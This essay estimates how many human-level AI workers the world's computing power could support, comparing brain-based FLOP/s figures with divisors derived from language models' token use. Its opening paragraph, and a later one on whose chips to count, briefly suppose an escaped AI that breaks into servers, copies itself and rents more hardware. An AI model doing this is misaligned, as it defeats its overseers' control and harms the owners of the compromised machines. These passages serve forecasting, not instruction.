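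A second scenario in the same post depends much less on the initial count. If people deliberately ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, one escaped system could break into some servers, copy itself, make money and rent more servers. The low starting number wouldn't protect anyone, because the rest of the world's hardware would still be available to it. The brain figure would mainly affect how much hardware the first few copies needed and how many copies the world's chips could eventually support.

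### Davidson's ten trillion

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) got a far larger population of AI workers than Karnofsky, even though he assumed each would take a hundred times as much compute to run. He was estimating how quickly AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it. He called AI at the final stage artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it can do essentially any cognitive task as well as a human professional. His best guess was that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and 10^16 FLOP/s to run.

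Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^20 seconds, or about 3 trillion years of work. With some other assumptions, Davidson's figures imply that about 10 trillion AGIs could run by the time anyone had trained one. He compared this with the tens of thousands of people who work on the software of leading AI systems, and concluded that computing power for running AGIs would be abundant.

No serious estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would overturn that conclusion. Ten trillion AGIs at 10^16 FLOP/s each use a total of 10^29 FLOP/s. That total would support only 30,000 AGIs if each used more than 3×10^24 FLOP/s, which is thousands of times Dettmers's estimate and approaches the 10^25 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for an emulation that included the brain's metabolism.

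The training requirement matters much more here. Davidson warned that if AGI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there may not be enough copies to speed up research significantly. At 10^16 FLOP/s per AGI, the compute used for a 10^28 FLOP training run could run about 32,000 AGIs for a year, which is about the number of human researchers. The brain figure then matters again, because 10^15 FLOP/s would give 320,000 AGIs, which might transform the field, while 10^17 FLOP/s would give 3,200, fewer than the people already working in it.

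Real training runs have been closer to the lower case. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI has projected that the largest run in 2028 could use about 1.6×10^28. These figures are for physical operations, while Davidson's requirements assume 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. But algorithms would have to be about 60 million times more efficient than in 2020 for the 2028 run to match 10^36. If AGI comes from a run of roughly the projected size, the initial population will probably be far below 10 trillion.

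The compute needed to train a model also tends to rise with the compute needed to run it, which complicates the threshold test. Developers usually train larger models on more data. Davidson suggests that a model ten times as large might take a hundred times as much compute to train. If so, a tenfold increase in b would multiply the training compute by 100, and the computing power used for training could then run 10 times as many copies. The first human-level AI would arrive later, but there would be more copies of it. The limits above therefore cover only how many workers a given set of chips could run, assuming that somebody has already trained the model.

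### Whose chips to count

The 2024 forecasters counted only the computing power that had trained the first human-level AI. For each year, they took Epoch AI's projection of the largest possible training run and assumed it would last 100 days, since developers rarely train for more than 180 days because their hardware and methods become outdated. They divided the projected FLOP by 100 days to get the cluster's speed. For the brain-based version of their count, they divided that speed by 10^15 FLOP/s. The last column shows the brain figure above which the cluster would run fewer than 30,000 AIs.

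| Year | Speed of the training cluster (FLOP/s) | AIs at 10^15 FLOP/s | Limit for 30,000 AIs (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.8×10^19 | 28,000 | 9×10^14 |
| 2026 | 1.1×10^20 | 110,000 | 4×10^15 |
| 2027 | 4.5×10^20 | 450,000 | 1.5×10^16 |
| 2028 | 1.8×10^21 | 1.8 million | 6×10^16 |
| 2030 | 2.2×10^22 | 22 million | 7×10^17 |

On the 2025 cluster, the AIs would outnumber the human researchers only if the brain figure were below a threshold almost exactly at Carlsmith's best guess. On the 2030 cluster, they would outnumber them at any figure in his range. The forecasters also considered that an early system might be much less efficient than a person and need, say, 1,000 times as many steps to do the same work. That would have the same effect as making b 1,000 times larger, and would reduce the 22 million AIs of 2030 to about 22,000.

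Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar count in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. That is equivalent to at least tens of millions of human-speed workers. For the 2027 cluster in the table to run 10 million, each would have to use less than 4.5×10^13 FLOP/s. His claim is therefore compatible with the lower part of the brain range, but not with Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s.

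Byrnes objected to counting only one cluster. He thought human-level AI would soon run on most of the world's chips, so he preferred to divide all of the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough from each chip to outbid every other customer of the cloud providers. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run human-level AI whoever won. Somebody might also steal or publish the model, competitors might catch up within months, or the AI might escape and copy itself.

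The forecasters replied that the AI could at first be confined to its developer's chips for a substantial time. Long-term contracts would probably tie up some of the world's computing power. A system barely at human level is less likely to escape than a more capable one, and a government might freeze development before competitors caught up. They expected only a few companies to be near the frontier, so including them would multiply the count by a small number. Another participant added that even a company with a very capable AI has to find customers before it can turn computing power into revenue.

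Byrnes answered that several of the forecasters' reasons for expecting a long pause at human level had no bearing on how far the AI would spread. For example, a war that stopped chip production wouldn't prevent anyone from running the AI on existing chips. He seems right about that. The point about contracts is stronger, though it supports a delay of months or a few years rather than a permanent limit.

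With the chips of 2025, the forecasters' method gives 28,000 AIs, and Byrnes's gives about 200 million even without home computers. The brain figure accounts for a factor of 10 of the difference, and the choice of chips for a factor of about 700. Part of that 700 arises because the reference stock is measured at peak speed, while a training run's size counts operations the chips actually performed. With usable compute in place of the reference stock, the choice of chips still accounts for a factor of about 70, so the brain figure is the main source of uncertainty only once people agree on whose chips to count.

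## Whether the brain figure is what an AI would need

Someone who divides the compute stock by 10^15 FLOP/s could mean that this much computation is enough for one worker, that no worker could run on less, or that the AI systems people build will use about that much. Carlsmith argued only that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough.

He illustrates the difference with a bridge. Suppose a town wants to build one across its river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. The only bridge it can study is an old one that contains 100,000 bricks. That many must be enough, but the minimum could be lower by an unknown amount, because the old builders may have wasted bricks. The count also doesn't predict how many bricks the town's own builders will use. If they are clumsy, they may need 300,000.

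The brain contains no FLOPs to count, so a researcher has to work out how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same job. That question has no answer until someone specifies what the computer and the brain must have in common.

How much compute an AI would need also depends on the work. Carlsmith's examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour, and reviewing a scientific paper within a week as well as an average reviewer would. His figure has to cover any such task that an ordinary brain can do, but it doesn't have to cover a single mind that matches the best humans at everything. Most jobs use only part of that range, so his figure may be too high for an AI worker that only writes software.

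### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

Carlsmith distinguishes four things people might mean by the FLOP/s equivalent to a brain:

- The least computation that could do the brain's tasks by any method. Studying one example can't establish this minimum, just as one old bridge can't establish the fewest bricks.
- The computation needed to do the tasks in a brain-like way. The answer depends on how close the likeness has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail run from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, and it is hard to justify picking any one of them.
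- The computation used by a system that does the tasks and that some feasible training process or engineering effort could produce. Estimating this requires a view about which systems researchers are able to find.
- A figure based on some other analogy with computers, such as a speed rating for the brain like the one on a chip's specification sheet. Carlsmith thinks these analogies either turn into the minimum or the brain-like figure, or raise new questions of their own.

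He isn't sure which of these Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though he finds some support for the minimum.

A forecast of the AI workforce needs the computation used by a system that people can produce. Dividing by the minimum computation that could do the work would instead estimate the most workers that the chips could ever support, which may require programs that nobody can find. The brain-like figure would suit workers that were software copies of brains, which Grace considered as one possible route.

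Carlsmith wanted a computing budget that was big enough in principle, and his median applies to one type of brain model, so his 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't estimate any of the four. Anyone who divides by it adds the assumption that the software that people find will need about as much computation as a fairly simple simulation of neurons and synapses.

### Simulating a machine and doing its job

That assumption could make the divisor far too high, because simulating a machine's parts usually takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. Simulating every transistor in Nvidia's V100 chip, for instance, would take about 200,000 times the FLOP/s that the chip performs. For the 6502 processor, the ratio was about a million.

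Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons to get intelligence is wasteful in the same way as simulating a pocket calculator's chip to multiply two numbers. A laptop can multiply the numbers directly in a few clock cycles. Simulating the chip would give the same answer, but it would be slower by orders of magnitude because the laptop would have to track thousands of transistors and wires as they interact.

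He later added an example from video games. Nintendo's SNES console, from 1990, ran at about 3 million cycles a second. In the 1990s, emulators (programs that imitate one machine on another) ran its games well on PCs about eight times as fast, although they generally needed patches for particular games. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to reach full speed on a PC a thousand times as fast as the console. A player would recognise the same game on either kind of emulator, but perfect accuracy took a PC more than a hundred times as fast as the earlier emulators needed. The real difference in computing power was probably larger, since newer PCs also do more in each cycle. Another emulator simulates every transistor of even older games, and in 2011 the fastest computers couldn't run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way.

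Deciding how far to reduce the brain figure is much harder. Byrnes would divide it by perhaps 100, which would lower 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^13 and raise the count on the reference stock from 20 million workers to 2 billion. Dividing by 200,000, the factor for the V100, would give 5×10^9 FLOP/s and 4 trillion workers. The comparison with chips gives no reason to prefer either factor, because nobody knows whether a synapse corresponds to a transistor or to a larger component. The brain also has parts smaller than synapses, such as the channels in a neuron's membrane, and an estimate based on spikes already leaves out most of their activity.

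Better measurements of the brain might not settle the matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns in the data, but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. Someone who understands a machine that poorly can also make the opposite mistake of choosing a model too simple to do the machine's job. Carlsmith warns that this could happen with the brain, in which case his figures would be too low.

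### Reasons an AI might need as much or more

Some tasks clearly take much less computation than a brain has available. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program far smaller than an insect's brain can beat any person at chess. Byrnes found this plausible because a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play at that level, and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that it wasn't clear how much better.

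He also expected that at least some tasks occupy most of the brain and that the brain does them nearly optimally. If he is right, an AI worker that can do everything a person can couldn't run on much less computation than the brain effectively uses. Carlsmith reports this view without investigating it. The claim is about the brain's methods, so an AI might still need far less computation than a simulation of the neurons that carry them out.

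Byrnes describes two schools of thought on how the brain's efficiency compares with what programmers can achieve. Some people expect AI to become much more efficient than the brain, because evolution barely selected for the ability to write code or invent technology. Others expect AI to remain much less efficient for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers would struggle to reproduce.

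Byrnes mostly rejects the second view. He thinks a small team could find the important design choices by trial and error. But he doubts that human brains waste much on irrelevant work such as processing smells, and thinks leaving it out would reduce the compute needed by perhaps a factor of two. He expects the difference in hardware to matter more. In his view, the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals between neurons, and a computer needs one much less.

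Even if efficient software is possible, the first human-level systems may not have it. Byrnes asks how much computation an AI would need about three years after the method became widely known, deliberately leaving out the early versions. Karnofsky and Davidson count the copies that could run as soon as someone has trained the first system, so Byrnes's low figure can't simply replace theirs.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected an AI to need much more compute. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median estimate from 108 of them was that an AI matching people on a set of tests would need 3×10^17 FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated. At that rate, the reference stock could run about 67,000 workers. Byrnes thought the median was more than 3,000 times too high. He suggested that the forecasters might be imagining a huge language model that passes the tests by brute force, whereas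 he was asking about an AI that could do original science.

Byrnes thinks the first such AI might not fill one of the world's largest computing clusters. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters, so a startup or a university group might find a much more efficient method first. His main doubt about his estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with scale. He considers it possible, but less likely, that they will find a method that works but surround it with components that contribute nothing. This happened with attention, the technique at the centre of today's language models. Researchers used it alongside other machinery for years before a 2017 paper showed that they could leave much of that machinery out.

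### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects predicting AI from biological quantities. He argues that the computation needed for a human-level AI depends on how much its builders know about making one, which can't be learned by measuring a brain. His main target is predictions of when AI will arrive, but the argument applies equally to the brain figure used as the divisor.

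He compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that a human-level AI should too, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because nobody understands the details of how either one does so. As he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". The first human-level AI might use more or less computation than a brain, and he sees no grounds for treating the two possibilities as equally likely and putting the brain figure in the middle.

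In the dialogue, Moravec replies that evolution is a blind process, so engineers with as much computation as evolution needed shouldn't have too much trouble matching the result. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to the vision and agility of spiders.

He is nevertheless confident that a mind could in principle run on fewer operations than the brain uses. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do a billion sequential steps in that time. A fast serial computer can imitate many slow processors by doing their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Transistors are also more precise than synapses. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. This last argument is weak, because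 a machine can waste energy on every operation without doing any unnecessary operations.

The argument from serial speed is fairly weak when the count is based on accelerators. An H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s by doing hundreds of thousands of operations in each clock cycle, so a program that did one step at a time would leave nearly all of the chip idle. An AI worker that ran this way might need fewer operations than a brain and still take up a whole chip.

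The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that biological estimates provide bounds. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Ajeya Cotra's brain-based forecast but still finds the method very useful. If an approach would work, researchers will use either it or one that needs less compute, so the compute it requires is an upper limit on what they need. Yudkowsky answers that this limit holds only if the approach would work, and he doubted that enlarging the language models of 2021 would produce human-level intelligence. The same condition applies to the compute needed to run an AI worker. The brain shows that human intelligence is possible, but nobody has demonstrated a program that achieves it by simulating neurons on 10^15 FLOP/s.

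Cotra's forecast has since been partly tested. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. He attributes this mainly to better algorithms, which reduced the computation needed for training about threefold a year, much faster than Cotra had assumed. Her biological estimates caused little of the error, and keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, would hardly have changed the result. AI had also not gone through the kind of fundamental change in method that Yudkowsky expected to make the calculation irrelevant.

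This record only mildly supports using a brain figure as a divisor, because a predicted date is much less sensitive to errors than a worker count. Alexander reports that the effective computation available for training, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown nearly elevenfold a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about a year, whereas a tenfold error in the divisor changes the worker count tenfold. The threefold annual gain from better algorithms also supports Yudkowsky's point that the requirement depends on knowledge. If the computation needed to run a worker fell as quickly, the divisor would shrink 27-fold in three years, while the compute stock, growing 2.5 times a year, would increase about 16-fold.

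### When the count is a lower bound

If somebody has software that does a person's work using at most 10^15 FLOP/s, the reference stock at peak speed can run at least 20 million such workers. More efficient software would raise that number.

Based on Carlsmith's probabilities, it is more likely than not that the chips could support at least 20 million workers, given the right software. Raising the confidence above 90% requires a budget of 10^21 FLOP/s per worker, which lowers the bound to 20 workers.

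The bound disappears if the available software is less efficient than the brain figure assumes. Let k be the computation a real AI worker uses, divided by the brain figure b. The number of workers is then:

N = C / (k × b)

With b at 10^15, the reference stock runs 20,000 workers if k is 1,000 and 2 billion if k is 0.01. C / b could be higher or lower than the true number unless someone can show that k is no greater than 1. Better software may eventually bring k below 1, but a forecast for a particular year depends on the value of k in that year.

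C / b is also not an upper bound on the number of workers the chips could ever support. To establish such a bound, someone would have to prove that no program could do a person's work with less computation than the brain figure, and Carlsmith doesn't attempt this with any of his methods.

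## What a trained model uses compared with a brain

When Moravec and Grace made their estimates, no program did a person's work, so they had to use the brain to estimate how much computation one would need. Language models now do some of that work, so researchers can estimate the FLOP/s for those tasks directly from a model's size and the amount of text it processes.

### From parameters to FLOP/s

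A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, it combines numbers representing the text so far with its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters add to the cost:

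FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

This formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is minor in a short text but grows with the text's length.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, but in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At 10 tokens a second, the model would need 10^12 to 6×10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range for the brain.

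Davidson did a similar calculation for GPT-4 in 2023. He assumed 10^12 FLOP per token and 10 tokens a second, which makes the divisor 10^13 FLOP/s. The cluster that trained GPT-4 ran at about 3×10^18 FLOP/s, so it could have run 300,000 copies.

Nobody has established that 10 tokens a second is the right speed for one worker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute. Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. The *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario describes 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that humans think at 10 words a second. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allows 100 output tokens a second for an agent that works continuously through an eight-hour day.

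Epoch AI also used results from METR, an organisation that measures how long people take to do software tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of the person's work.

| Basis for one worker's speed | Tokens per second | FLOP/s for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner monologue, 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 2×10^11 to 10^12 |
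| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 8×10^11 to 5×10^12 |
| Thinking, 10 words a second | 13 | 1.3×10^12 to 8×10^12 |
| Agent writing continuously | 100 | 10^13 to 6×10^13 |
| Tokens GPT-5 used per human hour of software work | 28 to 280 | 3×10^12 to 2×10^14 |

The three rows based on thought assume that a model gets as much done with each token as a person does with the same amount of thought. This assumption can be wrong in either direction. A model may write pages of reasoning about a bug that an experienced programmer would spot at once, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take. The last row avoids the assumption by measuring what the model used to finish the job. It is the best basis for a worker count, although it covers only software.

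A more recent test suggests that some tasks take fewer tokens. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (July 2026) reported on coding tasks given to Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. With 16 sessions running at once, the server produced 122 tokens a second, or 7.6 per session, and the median task took 38 minutes. That works out at about 17,000 tokens per task. Another model, GLM-5.2, produced tokens faster and finished sooner, and the same calculation also gives about 17,000.

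Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so there are 2.8 trillion of them if each takes 4 bits. Even if the model used all of them for every token, writing 17,000 tokens would take about 10^17 FLOP. For a task that would take a programmer an hour, that averages about 3×10^13 FLOP/s over the hour. This counts only the tokens the model writes.

Coding agents also read a lot of text, because they work in many short steps and the model needs everything that came before at each one. Reading would take far more computation than writing if the server reprocessed all that text at every step, so servers store their intermediate results and reuse them. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that in a benchmark based on long coding sessions, the server could reuse stored results for more than 95% of this text. Multiplying every token an agent reads by 2 FLOP per active parameter would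 therefore greatly overstate the computation.

### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI counts OpenAI's digital workers by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways. It started with about 480,000 H100-equivalents used for inference. These chips could do about 8×10^25 FLOP a day at their peak 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI's figure of 10^25 implies that they achieve about an eighth of their peak. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

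The second approach used ChatGPT's traffic. Epoch AI projected 4 billion messages a day from earlier usage figures and assumed 4,000 tokens per message, or 16 trillion tokens a day. It added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the models, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the estimate is at least plausible.

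Epoch AI first used human thinking speed. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens' worth in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. The METR tasks imply that GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches because it was unsure how much human thought one GPT-5 token is worth. Its median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

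The article says its own estimate is roughly 500 times the brain-based count of about 116,000, but 7 million is only about 60 times that count. A ratio of 500 would require about 58 million digital workers, which is closer to the 80 million based on thinking speed alone.

### The implied divisor

Working backwards from 7 million workers gives the FLOP/s that Epoch AI's method assigns to each of them. Averaged over 24 hours:

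10^25 FLOP ÷ 7 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7×10^13 FLOP/s

Epoch AI's workers do eight hours of work a day. If each one's computation is spread over those hours only:

10^25 FLOP ÷ 7 million ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 5×10^13 FLOP/s

The second number is the right one to compare with an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, because both describe the speed needed while working. A program running at 5×10^13 FLOP/s all day would do three of these eight-hour shifts.

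| Digital workers | Where the count comes from | FLOP/s over 24 hours | FLOP/s over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | Top of the 90% interval | 4×10^11 | 1.2×10^12 |
| 80 million | Thinking speed alone | 1.4×10^12 | 4×10^12 |
| 24 million | METR tasks, fewest tokens | 5×10^12 | 1.4×10^13 |
| 7 million | Both approaches combined | 1.7×10^13 | 5×10^13 |
| 2.4 million | METR tasks, most tokens | 5×10^13 | 1.4×10^14 |
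| 400,000 | Bottom of the 90% interval | 3×10^14 | 9×10^14 |

The median is about one-twentieth of Carlsmith's best guess, but within his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the worker count implies slightly less than 10^15 FLOP/s per worker. The divisor is probably a little less uncertain than the table suggests, because part of the spread in the worker count comes from uncertainty about OpenAI's chips.

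The overlap doesn't do much to confirm the brain estimates, because both ranges are so wide.

The implied divisor of 5×10^13 FLOP/s should be applied to usable compute, because Epoch AI's 10^25 FLOP counts only operations that the chips actually performed. The world's chips had about 2×10^21 FLOP/s of usable compute at the end of 2025. Dividing that by 5×10^13 gives 40 million workers running without a break, compared with 2 million at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Using the reference stock's peak speed instead would give 400 million, because it would include the time that chips spend idle or doing other work.

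A calculation that starts from the chips' peak speed should instead divide by the peak speed of the chips each worker takes up. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents have a 16-bit peak of 4.8×10^20 FLOP/s. If they do the work of 7 million people in eight-hour shifts, that equals about 2.3 million workers running around the clock. Each takes up about 2×10^14 FLOP/s of chip capacity, four times the computation it performs at the chips' lower precision.

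The peak compute available per session can be far higher on a small system. imec ran Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have a combined 16-bit peak of about 2×10^16 FLOP/s. Divided among 16 sessions, that is about 1.25×10^15 FLOP/s each, slightly above Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. But writing text at 7.6 tokens a second would use at most about 4×10^13 FLOP/s per session, even if every parameter were active. Much of the remaining capacity goes unused because moving data to and from memory takes time.

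A worldwide projection leads to a similar figure for frontier models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could build from the high-bandwidth memory shipped in 2025, 2026 and 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. For frontier models, the result is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in those three years will total about 130 million H100-equivalents. Each agent would then use 0.8 to 4 H100-equivalents, or 8×10^14 to 4×10^15 FLOP/s at peak.

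Li and Bye's central estimate for a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was 1.9 billion agents on the same hardware. By the same calculation, each would take up only about 7×10^13 FLOP/s. These are estimates of sessions, not human equivalents, and a session may do more or less in an hour than a person. But the choice of model alone changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58.

### GPT-3 and the brain's language areas

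Byrnes and a critic who replied to his 2023 post tried to compare a model with brain tissue more directly, using OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters for each token, so each pass through the model takes about 3.5×10^11 FLOP.

Byrnes guessed that two passes through GPT-3 do very roughly as much useful thinking as the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds. He assumed those areas make up about a tenth of the cortex, and estimated that GPT-3 uses about ten times fewer FLOP than they do. He therefore doubted that the brain gets dramatically more thinking out of each FLOP than a language model does, and suspected that it gets less.

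The critic thought GPT-3 and the brain's language areas used about the same amount of computation. If the whole brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s and the language areas account for a tenth of that, they perform 3×10^11 FLOP in 0.3 seconds. Two passes through GPT-3 take 7×10^11 FLOP, about twice as much. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, the language areas perform 3×10^12 FLOP in the same time, and GPT-3 uses about a quarter as much. The uncertainty in the brain figure is larger than either difference.

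They disagreed more about why the numbers were close. The critic argued that language models and the language cortex do mostly the same computation, citing experiments in which activity inside a model predicted recordings from people's brains. On this view, the brain uses only a small part of a very large network at any moment, while GPT-3 uses all of a smaller one every time. The critic also estimated that GPT-3 trained on almost a thousand times as much language as a brain learns from, which let it reach similar ability with a smaller network.

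Byrnes didn't think that similar activity showed that the computation was the same. Suppose the visual cortex were a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, but scientists had invented only fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Scientists comparing the two would find similar features in similar layers, and many would wrongly conclude that the cortex was a fully connected network.

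Another participant questioned whether the experiments showed even that much. Finding that part of the brain and part of a model both respond to the word "cat" doesn't show that the two can do the same things with the word.

The critic also insisted that GPT-3 should stand for the language areas only. Enlarging it would be like enlarging the language cortex alone, which wouldn't produce a whole mind. If that is right, the whole cortex would need roughly ten times the compute GPT-3 uses to run. Two passes every 0.3 seconds take 2.3×10^12 FLOP/s, so the figure for the whole cortex would be 2.3×10^13 FLOP/s, about half of Epoch AI's implied divisor.

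But GPT-3 was well short of human ability with language, so matching its FLOP to the language areas leaves out much of what those areas do. GPT-5 can debug programs that would take a person an hour, which GPT-3 could not. Yet GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and GPT-3's 350 billion is in the middle of that range. Comparing either model's FLOP per token with brain tissue would therefore give roughly the same answer, despite the difference in ability.

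### Why no fixed divisor fits

The computation a model uses to do an hour of human work depends on its size, the task, how long it reasons and how many attempts it makes. Developers and users can change all of these.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps usually improve the answer on hard problems. A user can also run several attempts in parallel and keep the best one. A model that uses 3×10^11 FLOP per token and 300,000 tokens per human hour of work, both near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5, needs 2.5×10^13 FLOP/s. Making ten attempts at every task raises that to 2.5×10^14, and forty attempts raise it to 10^15, which equals Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Making forty attempts at everything would be wasteful, but it may be worthwhile for an important proof or a security flaw.

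Developers can reduce the computation needed to run a model by training a smaller one on more data. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer can train a model half the size on twice the data with the same amount of computation. Training it on still more data can make up for the smaller size, and producing each token then takes half as much computation. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Researchers later found that about 20 per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of training computation, and developers who expect many users often go well beyond that.

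The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reasoning will be a lasting expense. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays again for every long chain of reasoning. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's reply, which disputes the assumption that a given result stays expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, a model matched an earlier score with 5 million tokens instead of the 43 million needed eight months before. Both points can be true, because the hardest problems that models can solve at any given time take a lot of computation, but the same problems take much less a year later.

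**Differences between tasks.** The computation a single AI model needs to do an hour of human work depends on the task. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, the computation needed to run AI can vary substantially between tasks. Suppose half of all working hours go to tasks that take 10^12 FLOP/s and the other half to tasks that take 10^14. The average is about 5×10^13 FLOP/s, and the world's usable compute at the end of 2025 could run 40 million workers at that average. The same chips could run 2 billion workers doing only the easy tasks, or 20 million doing only the hard ones. Nearly all the computation goes to the hard half, so a small change in the mix of tasks can greatly change the count.

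The same work also takes fewer resources each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

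How quickly costs fall depends on the task and on how long models have been able to do it. Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 a year for mathematics. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

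Other estimates of the speed vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and better hardware. It also cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

The price of AI can fall without any change in the FLOP per task, so the divisor doesn't shrink 13-fold a year. According to Roodman and Bye, AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, which leaves a factor of about 8.5 to explain. Part of that comes from using fewer FLOP per answer, and the rest from things like lower profit margins and chips that spend less time idle. Li found a 1.8-fold gain in agentic inference per unit of peak speed, which would account for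 some of it. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors also subsidise prices by covering AI companies' losses.

Even a much smaller decline in FLOP per task would quickly make a model-based count much larger than a brain-based one. If FLOP per task fell fourfold a year and the compute stock grew 2.5 times a year, the number of workers that could do today's tasks would grow a thousandfold in three years, compared with about 16-fold if the count used a fixed brain figure.

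People use much of the saving to run more AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Users who can afford ten times as many tokens may take on harder tasks or let agents check their work more often. The average computation per hour of useful work could therefore stay the same or rise while the cost of any given task falls.

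### Tasks that models cannot do

The main objection to a divisor based on existing models is that researchers can calculate it only for tasks the models complete. A model can't complete some tasks however many tokens it uses, and leaving those out makes the average compute look too low. A brain figure, by contrast, is supposed to cover everything a person can do.

Suppose a model can do 30 hours of a 40-hour job. Seven million digital workers could then do that part of about 9.3 million people's jobs, but they couldn't replace any of those people completely. If the remaining ten hours are tasks the model always fails, extra chips won't help.

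Occasional failures are easier to allow for. A model that succeeds at 62.5% of its attempts needs 1.6 attempts per success on average, so the divisor rises by 60%. This adjustment works only if failures are random and somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the full price of real work includes the retries, the checking and the person who approves the result, and expected that price to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score.

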